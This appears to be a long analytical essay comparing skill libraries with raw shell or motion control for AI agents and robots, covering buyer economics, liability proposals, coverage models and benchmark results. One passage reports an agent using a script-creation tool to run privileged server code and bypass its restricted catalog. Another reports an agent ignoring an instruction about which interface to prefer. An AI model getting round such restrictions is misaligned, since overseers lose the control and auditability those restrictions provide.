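Developers have since moved towards agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to business sense and what users want. The shift supports Gwern's argument about autonomy, but it is weaker evidence against skill libraries, because an agent can take plenty of initiative through sixty typed tools.

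### When a buyer prefers the restricted product

Buyers do not care only about capability. Suppose two products cost the same. One acts only through a library, and the other acts directly, succeeds more often and causes harm more often. Let *V* be the value of a completed task to the buyer and *L* the loss the buyer bears when the product causes harm. The restricted product is the better purchase if

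*V* × (success gap) < *L* × (harm gap).

The left side is what the buyer gives up per task by accepting the restriction, and the right side is the expected loss the restriction avoids. With *V* at $10 and a success gap of 20 percentage points, the restriction costs $2 per task. If the direct product causes one extra harm per 1,000 tasks, the two sides are equal when *L* is $2,000. A buyer who would lose more than that from a typical accident is better off with the library.

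| Success gap | Extra harms from the direct product | Break-even *L*, with *V* = $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1 per 1,000 tasks | $2,000 |
| 2 points | 1 per 1,000 tasks | $200 |
| 20 points | 1 per 100,000 tasks | $200,000 |

A misfiled document costs far less than $2,000 and a deleted customer database far more, so different buyers can reasonably choose differently. A market can therefore hold both kinds of product, and the conclusion that restricted products lose is too strong. If the library succeeds as often as direct control, it is the better choice whenever it prevents any harm the buyer would pay to avoid. Better models could change the answer by using raw control to widen the success gap, or by causing fewer accidents and so shrinking the harm gap.

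The buyer also has to know both gaps, and the gap in completed tasks is much easier to see than the gap in harms. In a trial of 100 tasks, a 20-point difference means about 20 more completed tasks. If the extra harms occur independently at a rate of one per 1,000, the trial has a 90% chance of containing none. After 1,000 tasks the chance is still about 37%. A buyer who judges by experience will therefore tend to choose the direct product too often, at least until one of these harms occurs.

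### Harm to other people

*L* includes only what the buyer pays. Suppose each accident costs $5,000 in total, of which the buyer bears $500 and strangers bear the rest, and the direct product causes one extra accident per 1,000 tasks. On each task, the buyer gains $2 of extra value for 50 cents of expected loss, so a buyer acting in their own interest chooses the direct product. Strangers lose an average of $4.50 per task, which leaves everyone together $3 worse off.

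Liability law can put the strangers' losses back into the buyer's decision. If the buyer has to compensate the strangers, *L* rises from $500 to $5,000, above the break-even point of $2,000. If the developer has to pay and passes the cost on, the direct product's price rises by $4.50 per task and the buyer again prefers the library. With these numbers, the choice changes only if victims recover at least a third of their losses. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that existing liability law may penalise the wrong parties and leave victims uncompensated when AI is involved.

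*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the US House of Representatives that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The buyer's calculation leaves out these losses to third parties. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, and because it concerns frontier AI, it may not apply to the maker of a simple kitchen robot. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports on a separate US draft, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. In Europe, a proposed AI Liability Directive was withdrawn, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law.

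The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, states in a model bill that frontier developers routinely use business contracts to disclaim liability and shift it to other companies. In the simple model this would be harmless, because the business customer would bear a larger *L* and choose accordingly. In practice the developer holds the test results, so the customer may accept a risk it cannot estimate.

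Some proposals would also apply directly to customers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a Senate discussion draft that would treat companies that substantially modify an AI product as its developers. A customer who added a shell to an agent sold with a fixed catalog might count as a developer under that rule.

None of these rules would require a skill library. They would reward any measure that makes accidents rarer or less costly, including using a more careful model or running the shell in an isolated container. A developer facing liability would choose a library only where it prevents harm at a lower cost than those alternatives.

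## How much of the work a finite library covers

A restricted product can fall behind its rivals because it has no skill for a request. Developers write skills for common requests first, so the missing skills are mostly for requests that are each rare but together make up a large part of the work. Developers are most tempted to add a raw-control fallback to handle these rare requests.

### A model of rare tasks

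Suppose people ask an office agent for 10,000 types of task, and each type's frequency is proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is its rank. The second most common type then comes up half as often as the first, and the hundredth a hundredth as often. If the library has a skill for each of the *n* most common types, its coverage is

*H*(*n*) / *H*(10,000), where *H*(*n*) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*.

*H*(10,000) is about 9.79, so skills for the 100 most common types cover 5.19/9.79, or 53%, of requests, and skills for the 1,000 most common cover 76%. *H*(*n*) grows roughly as the logarithm of *n*, so each tenfold increase in the library adds about 23 percentage points. The last 9,000 skills would add about as much coverage as the 900 before them, and the rarest would be used about once in 98,000 requests.

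This illustration does not estimate any real workload. The result depends heavily on how steeply frequency falls with rank. The top 100 skills would cover only 30% of requests if frequency fell as 1/*r*^0.8, but 93% if it fell as 1/*r*^1.5.

A finite library is less likely to cover a long task fully, because one missing step can stop the whole task. If the library covers each step with probability 0.98, independently of the others, it fully covers a 20-step task 0.98²⁰ = 67% of the time and a 50-step task 36% of the time. A planner that used a fallback for only 2% of its steps would use it in about a third of its 20-step tasks. To cover 95% of 50-step tasks, the library would have to cover 99.9% of steps.

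The assumption of independence is probably too pessimistic. A task that needs the same missing function ten times has only one gap, and a planner can sometimes find a way to do the task without that function. Many office tasks are also fairly short. In the experiments by Mak and colleagues, agents with typed tools made a median of 13 or 14 calls per task, depending on the benchmark. If a library had a 98% chance of covering each step, it would fully cover about three quarters of 14-step tasks. But as developers give agents longer jobs, an unchanged library covers a smaller share of them.

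### How concentrated real requests are

Anthropic (2026) matched a February 2026 sample of Claude use to O*NET, a US government catalogue of work tasks. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations in the company's chat service and 33% of traffic from developers who build Claude into their own products. The figures for November 2025 were 24% and 32%. The top ten types make up 30% of requests in the 1/*r* model, so chat requests are more varied than in the model and developer traffic is slightly less varied.

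The comparison is loose because the result depends on how finely researchers divide the work. When Anthropic (2026) sorted later conversations into more than 30 kinds of output, three kinds (explanations, documents and guidance) made up 43%. A library can't cover those requests with three skills, since two documents may need data from different systems. Many explanations, though, need no tool.

Businesses faced the problem of rare cases before language models. In robotic process automation, scripts operate existing programs through their screens, for example by copying an address from one form to another. Each script is in effect a skill that somebody has to build. *Robotic Process Automation* (van der Aalst et al., 2018) divides work by frequency. The most common cases justify traditional automation, scripts handle repetitive work that is too infrequent to justify it, and people handle the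 rare cases, which are not always possible or economical to automate.

Van der Aalst writes in *On the Pareto Principle in Process Mining* that 20% of a process's variants often account for 80% of what happens. But this pattern may appear only after an analyst removes rare activities from the data. In one example, each of the 14,992 cases follows a different sequence of steps. Removing the rare activities leaves 20 variants, four of which cover 80% of cases. The example looks constructed, because the counts fall by almost exactly a third from each variant to the next. It still shows why data concentrated in a few variants can mislead the designer of a skill library, since an agent has to carry out the rare steps that an analyst can ignore.

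The available data on household robots mostly describe what people want them to do. In *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 1,461 people which of about 2,000 activities they wanted a robot to do. Scrubbing the bathroom floor scored near the top and playing games near the bottom. The Gini index of the scores was 0.158, where 0 means every activity scored the same, so people's wishes were spread widely across the activities.

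The researchers then defined 1,000 activities in detail and found that most object types appeared in only a few of them. Habitat 2.0, an earlier simulator, could support only 23% of the activities. Many of the activities involve liquids or cloth, which would also be difficult for a kitchen robot that can only reach, grasp, push and release.

These scores do not show how often each job comes up. Someone may badly want a robot to clean the bathtub but need it only once a month. *Why Automate This?* (2025) compares the scores with time-use data to learn why people want tasks automated. But time spent is a poor substitute for a log of requests, because an hour of cooking can include one task or twenty.

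### Counting missing tools

Published tools for software agents leave many kinds of work uncovered. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Only 2,060 of the 18,796 tasks in O*NET (11%) had a matching tool. Many of the other tasks are physical, and matching tools to tasks is less reliable at this level of detail, so the 11% figure is a poor estimate of coverage for office work.

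General-purpose tools, such as those that run code or control a browser, made up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads, and their share of monthly downloads rose from 41% to 50%. Gaps in what the narrow tools cover could explain this. However, downloads don't measure actual use, and about 90% of downloads were for software and IT work, where people may want to run code anyway.

*OSWorld-MCP* shows how much work a general tool catalog covers. To make tools for a test of agents on ordinary desktop programs, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) had a language model attempt every task in code, turned its 72 working solutions into tools, and added 192 from elsewhere. At least two reviewers examined each candidate and removed duplicates and tools that suited only one task. The final 158 tools could make 250 of the 361 tasks (69%) substantially more efficient, and none helped with the other 111.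 Coverage is probably below 69%, because a tool can speed up a task without being enough to finish it.

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave agents publicly available tool catalogs for three business platforms: ServiceNow for IT requests, GitLab for software projects, and ERPNext for business records. On ServiceNow, 210 of 330 tasks were impossible because the catalog had no tool for jobs such as ordering equipment or reading a dashboard chart. One agent that was asked to order an iPad found the item but had no way to order it, so it filed a support ticket instead.

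The table compares agents limited to a catalog with agents that had a terminal, only on tasks that the catalog could in principle handle. Both used Claude Opus 4.6.

| Platform | Tools in catalog | Tasks within reach | Success with catalog | Success with terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 120 of 330 (36%) | 30% | 81% |
| GitLab | 81 | 127 of 192 (66%) | 69% | 82% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 197 of 207 (95%) | 72% | 76% |

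The catalog agents did worse even on these tasks. Bechard and colleagues attribute this to tools that accept too few settings. A tool for reporting an incident, for example, may offer only a few fields although the platform accepts dozens. A library can therefore have a skill for a type of task and still fail to cover many tasks of that type.

The benchmark has exactly ten examples of each task type, however common that type is in practice, so the 64% of ServiceNow tasks that were out of reach does not measure the share of real requests that would be. The researchers also used the catalogs as they found them, and a developer who knew the tasks could fill many of the gaps. Comparable counts from agents in everyday use do not seem to be public, and for household robots there is not even a good record of what people ask for.

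### Flexible skills and what they still restrict

The coverage model overstates the problem because it assumes one skill per type of task. Primitives can be combined, so a few flexible ones might cover much of the rare work. ERPNext's seven tools covered 95% of its tasks because they could create, read and update records of any type, while ServiceNow's 83 tools did narrower jobs. But the platforms and tasks also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flexibility.

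In a more controlled test, Bechard and colleagues replaced each catalog with a single tool that could send any request to the platform, using a stored login. The agent had no shell and could not save files. With Claude Opus 4.6, this one flexible skill raised success across all 729 tasks from 39.2% with the catalogs to 79.2%, about the same as the 78.7% with a terminal.

A skill that accepts a wide range of parameter values leaves a reviewer with little to rely on. Let *E*(*L*) be the set of effects the planner can produce by combining calls to library *L*. Accepting more parameter values can add effects to *E*(*L*) but cannot remove any, so coverage rises or stays the same, and the number of harmful effects the library rules out falls or stays the same.

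| Tool | What the planner chooses | What the tool still rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Create an incident, with five fields | Values of the five fields | Other actions and types of record |
| Create, read or update any record | Type of record and its contents | Direct deletion |
| Send any request to one platform | Operation, target and contents | Direct requests to other systems |
| Shell | Any command | Nothing |

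In the table, the platform's login and other lower-level limits may still block some effects, even with a shell.

The benefits of some flexibility far outweigh the loss of safety. ERPNext's catalog had no tool for deleting records, so the agent could not complete ten of the 207 tasks, but it also could not delete a record directly. The catalog resembles the corridor list that leaves out only cell 8. The restriction is still incomplete, because a tool that updates any record can overwrite valuable data.

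A single flexible tool can also undermine a narrow catalog. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the catalog agent needed data that no tool exposed, so it used a script-creation tool to write code that ran on the platform's server with the full privileges of the agent's login. The agent could bypass the catalog even without a shell. Bechard and colleagues note that such a script is harder to audit than the direct request it replaced.

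Robotics shows a similar trade-off. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 on 17 tasks with a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a dexterous hand. In one version, the model combined fixed primitives. In the other, it set the terms of a reward function, such as the robot's target body height, and an optimiser worked out the joint movements. The reward version reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for the version using primitives.

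Newer models might do better with the same primitives, so the size of the gap may be out of date. But someone could still review every reward term without knowing which movements their combinations would produce. For example, the reward version could make the four-legged robot stand up and walk on its hind legs, a movement the optimiser worked out while the robot was operating.

### Four responses to an uncovered task

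When a request falls outside the library, the developer can have the system refuse it or hand it to a person, add a skill for it, or let the system use raw control, as Claude's desktop app does where no connector exists. The drawbacks of each option depend on how often the request comes up.

Suppose an office agent receives 100,000 requests a year, distributed as in the 1/*r* model. A completed task is worth $30, a person's time costs $20 per task, and writing and reviewing a new skill costs $500. Raw control causes one extra accident per 1,000 tasks, at $2,000 per accident, for an expected loss of $2 per task. The comparison leaves out the cost of running the agent, which is small. Bechard and colleagues' terminal agents cost an average of $0.09 to $1.22 per task, depending on the model.

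| Response | About 100 requests a year (rank 100) | About 10 a year (rank 1,000) | About 1 a year (rank 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Hand to a person | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Add a skill, over one year | $5 | $50 | $500 |
| Open raw control | $2 | $2 | $2 |

If the developer rules out raw control, a new skill is cheaper than a person for any type of task that comes up more than 25 times a year. The 408 most common types meet this condition, so the developer would build a library that covers 67% of the work and leave the rest to people. With raw control available at $2 per task, a skill must run more than 250 times a year to pay for itself. Only the 40 most common types come up that often, so the developer would have no commercial reason to write the other 368 skills.

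If the cost of a skill fell to $50 and raw control were still ruled out, it would be worth writing skills for the top 4,086 types, which cover 91% of requests. AI may already be lowering this cost. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new tool packages in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. Agents can also write skills for themselves, but review may not get cheaper as quickly as writing.

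The $2 for raw control is the least certain number in the table. If an accident costs $20,000, raw control is as expensive as a person, and if an accident costs more than that, raw control is more expensive. The planner may also use the fallback on requests the library already covers. With 408 skills, 33% of requests need the fallback. If the extra accidents occur at the same rate across all requests, the expected loss is about $6 for each request that needs the fallback.

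An instruction may not stop the planner from overusing a fallback. Bechard and colleagues gave one agent both a terminal and a browser and told it to prefer the terminal for data operations. When the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 82% of its calls on ServiceNow still went through the browser.

A developer can combine two of the responses by having a person approve each use of raw control. If the person earns $40 an hour, a two-minute check costs $1.33, far less than the $20 it costs to do the task by hand. The check prevents accidents only if the person can tell what the command will do by reading it.

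## Robot experiments comparing curated skills, raw actions and end-to-end policies

Coverage figures don't determine which design performs better, because a planner may misuse a library that contains every skill a task needs, and a robot with full control may never learn to use that control. Researchers have compared skill libraries and raw control directly, mostly on simulated arms. Even the least restricted policies in these experiments usually command hand movements and leave the joint torques to an ordinary controller.

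### Why four skills failed at peg insertion

In 2021, Nasiriany and colleagues trained a simulated arm by reinforcement learning on eight tasks, such as opening a door, stacking blocks and inserting a peg into a block. They varied what the learner could use.

| Available actions | Average success |
|---|---|
| Four skills and small free movements | 90% |
| Four skills only | 79% |
| Small free movements only | 19% |

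The skills-only version did about as well as the full version on most tasks but failed at peg insertion. Each task counts for 12.5 points of the average, so this failure alone could explain the 11-point gap between the two versions.

Nasiriany and colleagues attribute the failure to skills that are not expressive enough for the insertion phase, and their description of the code suggests why. To insert a peg, a robot has to shift it slightly, sense the result and shift it again. Of the four skills, only reach can move the hand while it stays closed around the peg. Grasp and push move with the gripper open, and release opens it, so all three would drop the peg. Reach starts by lifting the hand, so a robot with the peg halfway in would have to pull it out to correct its position. Reach also fixes its target before it starts moving, so it can't choose a better one when the peg catches on an edge.

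The robot with all five options picked up the peg with grasp, lined it up with reach, and needed the fallback, small free movements, only for the insertion. A skill could also have handled the insertion, but this library didn't include one. In the theory of options, a skill's policy can respond to every new observation, including contact forces.

The 19% result mostly reflects how hard it was to learn the tasks using only small movements. These movements can reproduce anything the skills do, but the learner started from scratch and in most tasks never got past the first stage. The versions with skills also earned extra reward for aiming at sensible places, such as an object they could grasp. The full system failed a pick-and-place task without this reward, so the skills alone do not account for the 71-point gap.

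The learner could use the fallback to fill only short gaps in the skill library. When the researchers removed either reach or grasp, the robot failed the pick-and-place task, although a long enough series of small movements could have replaced the missing skill.

### Low-level access that the planner could not use

*Language to Rewards* supports a similar warning about a very different planner. GPT-4 scored 40 points lower with fixed skills than with reward functions, but one of those skills was close to raw control. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 three functions for the four-legged robot: face a direction, walk at given speeds, and set the joint angles of a leg. The third let GPT-4, in principle, put the legs in almost any position.

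GPT-4 also had examples of joint angles in its prompt. It did well at "sit down", which was close to one of the examples. Low-level access let the planner command more movements but did not give it the knowledge to command them well, and it generally failed when a task required an unfamiliar one.

The skills for the other robot, an arm with a dexterous hand, were much more restrictive. GPT-4 could only move the palm to a point, open the hand or close it. These skills reduced a hand with 20 joints to a simple gripper.

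The 40-point gap reflects more than the choice of interface. The optimiser in the reward version revised the joint movements at every control step and knew where everything was in the simulation. The version with fixed skills did not have these advantages. On a real arm, the researchers demonstrated only pushing and grasping, and they had to add a reward term for steady movement because the optimiser found manoeuvres that the hardware could not perform.

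### Removing human-made skills in steps

In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write Python programs to control simulated robots. The seven main tasks ranged from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms, with 100 trials per task in each condition.

A high-level function might find an object's position or a possible way to grasp it. In the low-level conditions, a model had to build such functions itself from an image-segmentation tool and an inverse-kinematics solver, which calculates the joint angles that put the hand in a given position.

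| Condition | Functions | Information for the model | Programs per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Exact positions from the simulator | One |
| S2 | High-level | Positions estimated from camera images | One |
| S3 | Low-level, with usage examples | As S2 | One |
| S4 | Low-level, without examples | As S2 | One |
| M1 | High-level | As S2, plus each program's output and errors | Several |
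| M2 | High-level | As M1, plus camera images | Several |
| M3 | High-level | As M1, plus a written account of what changed in the scene | Several |
| M4 | Low-level, with usage examples | As M3 | Several |

With one program per trial, average success fell at each step from S1 to S4. Only the step from S2 to S3 removes human-made skills. The step from S1 to S2 removes perfect perception, and the step from S3 to S4 removes the examples. Programs that failed to run explain only part of the decline.

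For comparison, seven of the researchers wrote and debugged their own programs with the same functions, which succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. No model matched that rate on a single attempt in S4. The strongest models tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, came out in late 2025, so the size of the gap is probably out of date.

Feedback made up for the missing skills. With several attempts and a written account of each change, Gemini 3 Pro did better with low-level functions (M4) than with high-level functions and one attempt (S2). It did about as well in M4 as it did with high-level functions and the same feedback (M3), but Fu and colleagues show this parity only for Gemini 3 Pro, and M4 included usage examples that M3 lacked. Adding raw camera images to the written feedback lowered success.

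The "low-level" programs here call inverse-kinematics solvers and motion planners rather than setting torques. These tools can check for collisions and rule out positions the arm can't reach. On one real robot, the movement function also accepted a maximum force. The parity result therefore suggests that a strong planner doesn't need ready-made grasping routines, but it doesn't show that the planner can work without the underlying controllers. Even at this level, the programs are about as hard for a reviewer to assess as the small free movements of the 2021 arm.

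#### A library made from the models' own programs

The models kept writing similar helper functions in the low-level conditions. Fu and colleagues collected the successful S3 programs from all 12 models, extracted the functions and asked Gemini 3 Pro to find recurring logic that was not specific to one task. This produced a library of nine functions.

Each of the nine combines calls and calculations that a program could already make, so adding them doesn't let the planner do anything new. They save it from rewriting code it sometimes gets wrong. The researchers selected them because they came from programs that worked, which is a weaker test than a safety review.

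The full agent, CaP-Agent0, used this library with low-level functions and written feedback. At each turn, it generated nine candidate programs and merged them into one. It matched or beat the researchers' programs on four of the seven tasks, though it could check the result and try again, while their programs ran only once. In a simulated house, a wheeled robot picked up a radio in 56% of 25 trials with the agent and 36% with a human-written program. It picked up a soda can 72% of the time with either one.

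Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small and much weaker planner, improved without feedback or lower-level access. Before training, it often moved the hand to where a cube should go and opened the gripper without having picked anything up. Fu and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in simulation, using the high-level functions. On a real arm, its success rate rose from 24% to 84% at lifting a cube and from 12% to 76% at stacking two. The human-written programs reached 92% and 84%.

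### End-to-end policies as callable skills

CaP-X also compared its agent with three VLAs: OpenVLA, an open model, and π0 and π0.5 from Physical Intelligence. The test, LIBERO-PRO, alters familiar tabletop tasks by swapping the positions of objects or by changing the instruction so that the robot has to handle a different object. OpenVLA and π0 failed throughout. When objects were moved, π0.5 did better than the agent, but it almost never followed a changed instruction.

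The weak result for π0.5 depended on its training. In *Harness VLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a different fine-tuned version on the same suites, and it did far better than the CaP-X agent. They then used this version as one skill in a library, without changing its weights. The table averages results over the three groups of ten tasks that both teams used.

| System | Objects moved | Instruction changed |
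|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA and π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 in the CaP-X comparison | 25% | 1% |
| CaP-X agent | 20% | 16% |
| Zhang and colleagues' π0.5, alone | 60% | 53% |
| The same π0.5 as a skill, with GPT-5.5 as planner | 75% | 83% |
| The same π0.5 as a skill, with Claude Opus 4.7 as planner | 86% | 90% |
| The same π0.5 as a skill, with GPT-6 Astra as planner | 99% | 96% |

Harness VLA has seven skills for tabletop work. Six are conventional controllers that move the hand, turn the wrist or operate the gripper. The seventh, VLA_ACT, runs the VLA in short bursts for contact with objects, such as grasping or pressing a button. The planner reads the instruction, moves the hand near the right object and calls VLA_ACT. If the grasp fails, the planner repositions the hand and tries again. When run alone, the VLA often repeated a movement from its training even when the instruction or layout had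 changed.

The library accounts for only part of the improvement. The planner first practised each task in one layout, where it could reset the scene, and kept notes on what worked. When Zhang and colleagues tested one group of tasks without these notes, using Claude, success with moved objects dropped from 87% to 31%, below the 42% the VLA achieved alone. Success with changed instructions dropped only from 87% to 79%, still well above the VLA's 45%. The library and planner were enough to follow new instructions, but most of the gain with moved objects came from practice.

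Harness VLA also improved results in RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen, where a different VLA succeeded 30.0% of the time alone. When a planner could call that VLA as a skill, the success rate rose to 57.2% with GPT-5.5 and 59.2% with GPT-6 Astra. The gap between the planners was much larger on multi-step tasks of kinds absent from the VLA's training. The VLA alone succeeded on 5.0% of these, compared with 13.8% with GPT-5.5 as planner and 42.5% with GPT-6 Astra. A better planner can therefore get much more out of an unchanged library, so progress in AI can benefit skill libraries as well as direct control.

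However, this design is slow. In a separate set of LIBERO-PRO runs, planning with extensive reasoning averaged almost nine minutes per attempt, with a 78.5% success rate. Recorded procedures that ran without the planner achieved 72.6%, although the researchers chose the best one for each task using the same layouts they tested it on. A factory could use such recordings for fixed routines, but a new request would still need the planner.

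Harness VLA has a fixed list of skills, and the planner can't add to it or send torques itself. But one skill, VLA_ACT, accepts a free-text prompt and passes control of the arm to a neural network. Like a software tool named "run this code", it keeps the list short while allowing almost anything to happen inside one item. In two-armed tasks, 47% of the planner's calls went to VLA_ACT. The log would show which skill ran and with what prompt, but a reviewer of the library could not work out the possible movements in advance.

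### Skills as a way to train a network

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PrimitiveVLA*, used skills to organise a VLA's training. They defined 11 primitives, including grasp, pull and twist, and automatically cut demonstrations of whole tasks into these pieces, so pulling open a cabinet and pulling open a microwave became examples of the same primitive. After training, a vision-language model plans the sequence of primitives, the VLA carries out each one, and a short program determines when to start the next.

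The researchers applied this method to three VLAs. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning method.

| VLA | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 70.6% → 79.8% | 7.4% → 45.5% | 4.5% → 38.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 89.7% → 94.7% | 13.5% → 71.0% | 3.8% → 66.5% |
| π0.5 | 96.8% → 96.2% | 56.0% → 75.5% | 30.5% → 80.3% |

On familiar tasks, the weakest VLA gained 9.2 points, the middle one gained 5.0, and the strongest, π0.5, lost 0.6. This fits the idea that skills mainly help weak learners, although π0.5 had little room to improve. On a real arm, the primitives raised π0.5's success rate on familiar tasks from 70% to 90%. All three models gained a lot on new and long tasks in simulation.

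Primitives also reduced the need for data. OpenVLA averaged 80.3% across four groups of familiar tasks when trained on primitives with half the demonstrations, compared with 78.7% when trained the standard way with all of them.

Some of these gains came from marking the relevant object with a coloured mask, so that an instruction becomes "grasp the object with green mask". For OpenVLA-OFT, the masks alone raised success on new tasks from 13.5% to 60.0%, while the primitives alone raised it only to 15.0%. Primitives mattered more on long tasks, where they alone raised success from 3.75% to 52.3%. The arm returned to its starting position after each part of a long task, which made the transitions between parts easier than in ordinary use.

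PrimitiveVLA's skills do little to restrict the robot. One network carries out all 11 primitives, and nothing in its training guarantees that a call to "grasp" will produce only a grasp. The skill names make the plan readable and help the network reuse what it has learned, but they don't limit the robot to reviewed behaviors.

*EmbodiedSkills* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "skill" differently, mostly for steps in making a decision, such as observing the scene, proposing actions and predicting their results. An unchanged policy proposes five actions, three separately trained models predict the result of each action, and the system carries out the most promising one.

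Better selection among the original policy's proposed actions raised success from 76.28% to 78.64% on MetaWorld, a set of 50 simulated tasks, and from 33.94% to 36.83% with CLIPort, a policy that picks up and places objects. In a test that required five tasks in a row, success rose from 77.10% to 77.90%. Because the action always comes from the original policy, these gains provide little evidence about whether a library of manipulation skills helps or hurts.

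### Contact as the recurring gap

Insertion has remained difficult for code-writing agents. Fu and colleagues say programmatic control is brittle when a robot needs continuous feedback, as in insertion or pouring, and suggest leaving the detailed movements to a VLA. The four-skill library also failed during insertion in 2021, although the planners and the code have changed almost completely since then.

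End-to-end policies have improved on this kind of work. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a vision-language model with 552 billion parameters and trained a smaller network to turn its internal representations into arm movements. They used the same kind of movement network with models as small as 2 billion parameters to test whether the size and quality of the pretrained model mattered.

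A real two-armed robot plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 trials with the largest model and 4 of 10 with a 2-billion-parameter model. The improvement was mainly in aligning and inserting the plug, with less change in reaching and grasping. With so few trials, two equally good policies would differ by at least five successes about 6% of the time.

The large model also needed less robot data. In one simulated test, it succeeded in 87.8% of attempts with 10 demonstrations per task, while the small model needed 50 to reach 85.6%. PrimitiveVLA roughly halved the demonstrations OpenVLA needed. A larger pretrained model may therefore reduce the need for demonstrations as primitives do, perhaps by more, though the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison. But the larger model ran on four high-end graphics processors instead of one.

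Tasks that involve difficult contact remain unsolved even at this scale. In a simulated two-handed assembly task with widely varied scenes, no policy in the ScaleVLA comparison succeeded more than 1.3% of the time. None of these policies was compared with a skill library that had an insertion skill, so the results do not show that the end-to-end approach is better for such tasks.

A narrow policy can do very well at insertion. *InsertAnything* (2026) describes one trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, using force feedback and no demonstrations on a real robot. After practising with a single hexagonal peg and hole, it succeeded in 95.0% of attempts across eight real insertion tasks that were not part of its training. The tightest holes in these tests had a nominal clearance of 0.02 millimetres. A positioning error of 0.1 millimetres is five times that clearance, so a controller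 with that error has to use contact forces to guide the peg in.

Such a policy could become another primitive in a library. A developer whose robot fails only at insertion could then add a skill for that phase without allowing free movement in every task. Reviewers could not check the network line by line, as they could the 2021 controllers, but they could let it run only near an approved hole and measure how hard it pushes. The InsertAnything tests already recorded peak contact forces when the robot had the hole's position slightly wrong.

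## Software-agent experiments comparing tool catalogs with shell access

Researchers can compare interfaces more cleanly on computers than on robots because they can copy a simulated office, give the same model the same task in each copy, and change only how the model acts. Agents with a shell have mostly done better in these comparisons. But a typed tool catalog both allows fewer actions than a shell and makes the model express them as function calls instead of commands. Only the first difference matters to the safety argument for skill libraries, so a developer of a restricted agent needs to know which difference reduces performance more.

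### From special tools to a bare shell

CodeAct, a method introduced in 2024, has models write short programs instead of the usual function calls in JSON, a structured text format. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) credit it with up to 20% higher success and 30% fewer turns on tasks that need several tools in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*. The designers of SWE-agent, a coding agent from the same year as CodeAct, instead gave the model special tools for working with code, and their results suggested that clear, simple tools help.

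Some of the same researchers later wrote mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of code that give a model only bash, the standard Linux shell. The maintainers of SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real software bugs, use it for a separate leaderboard because the top entries on the main one wrapped models in elaborate software, which made it hard to tell how good the models themselves were. The maintainers chose a bare shell to make the comparison fair, so their choice does not show that it is the best interface. Later examples suggest that it may be. Live-SWE-agent, which starts with a shell and writes its own tools, reached first place on one version of the test, and the hosting company Vercel replaced most of the tools in one of its agents with a shell.

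### Five interfaces for office work

Mak and colleagues, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, compared the options most directly. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same tasks with five interfaces:

- typed tools, called directly;
- programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes programs that can act only through the typed tools;
- bash alone;
- bash and the typed tools together;
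- bash with a permanent folder where the agent can save its own tools for later tasks.

The tasks came from two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany, the simulated software firm where the office agent works, has 174 tasks, including screening résumés against hiring requirements and keeping two issue trackers in sync. Scripts give partial credit for each checkpoint the agent reaches. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, such as reviewing a contract or valuing a company in a spreadsheet. A language model scores the results against a list of criteria.

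| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Programmatic tool calling | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Bash | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Bash and typed tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| Bash and saved tools | 67.1% | 66.4% | 46.9% | 45.9% |

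Bash alone scored 22 to 25 points higher than typed tools on TheAgentCompany and 5 to 7 points higher on APEX-Agents. The difference in fully completed tasks was similar. With Opus 4.8, the completion rate rose from 24.1% with typed tools to 50.6% with bash on TheAgentCompany, and from 24.2% to 30.0% on APEX-Agents. The three interfaces that included a shell had nearly equal scores. Adding typed tools to bash changed the average by less than one point on either benchmark, well within the margin of error.

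The shell also reduced token use and cost. On TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 averaged 264,000 tokens ($0.37) per task with bash and 945,000 ($1.20) with typed tools. GPT-5.5 used only 19% fewer tokens with bash there, but both models used about 46% fewer on APEX-Agents. A shell command can search a large file and return only the relevant lines, whereas a typed tool that returns the whole file adds all of it to a conversation that the model has to process again at every step.

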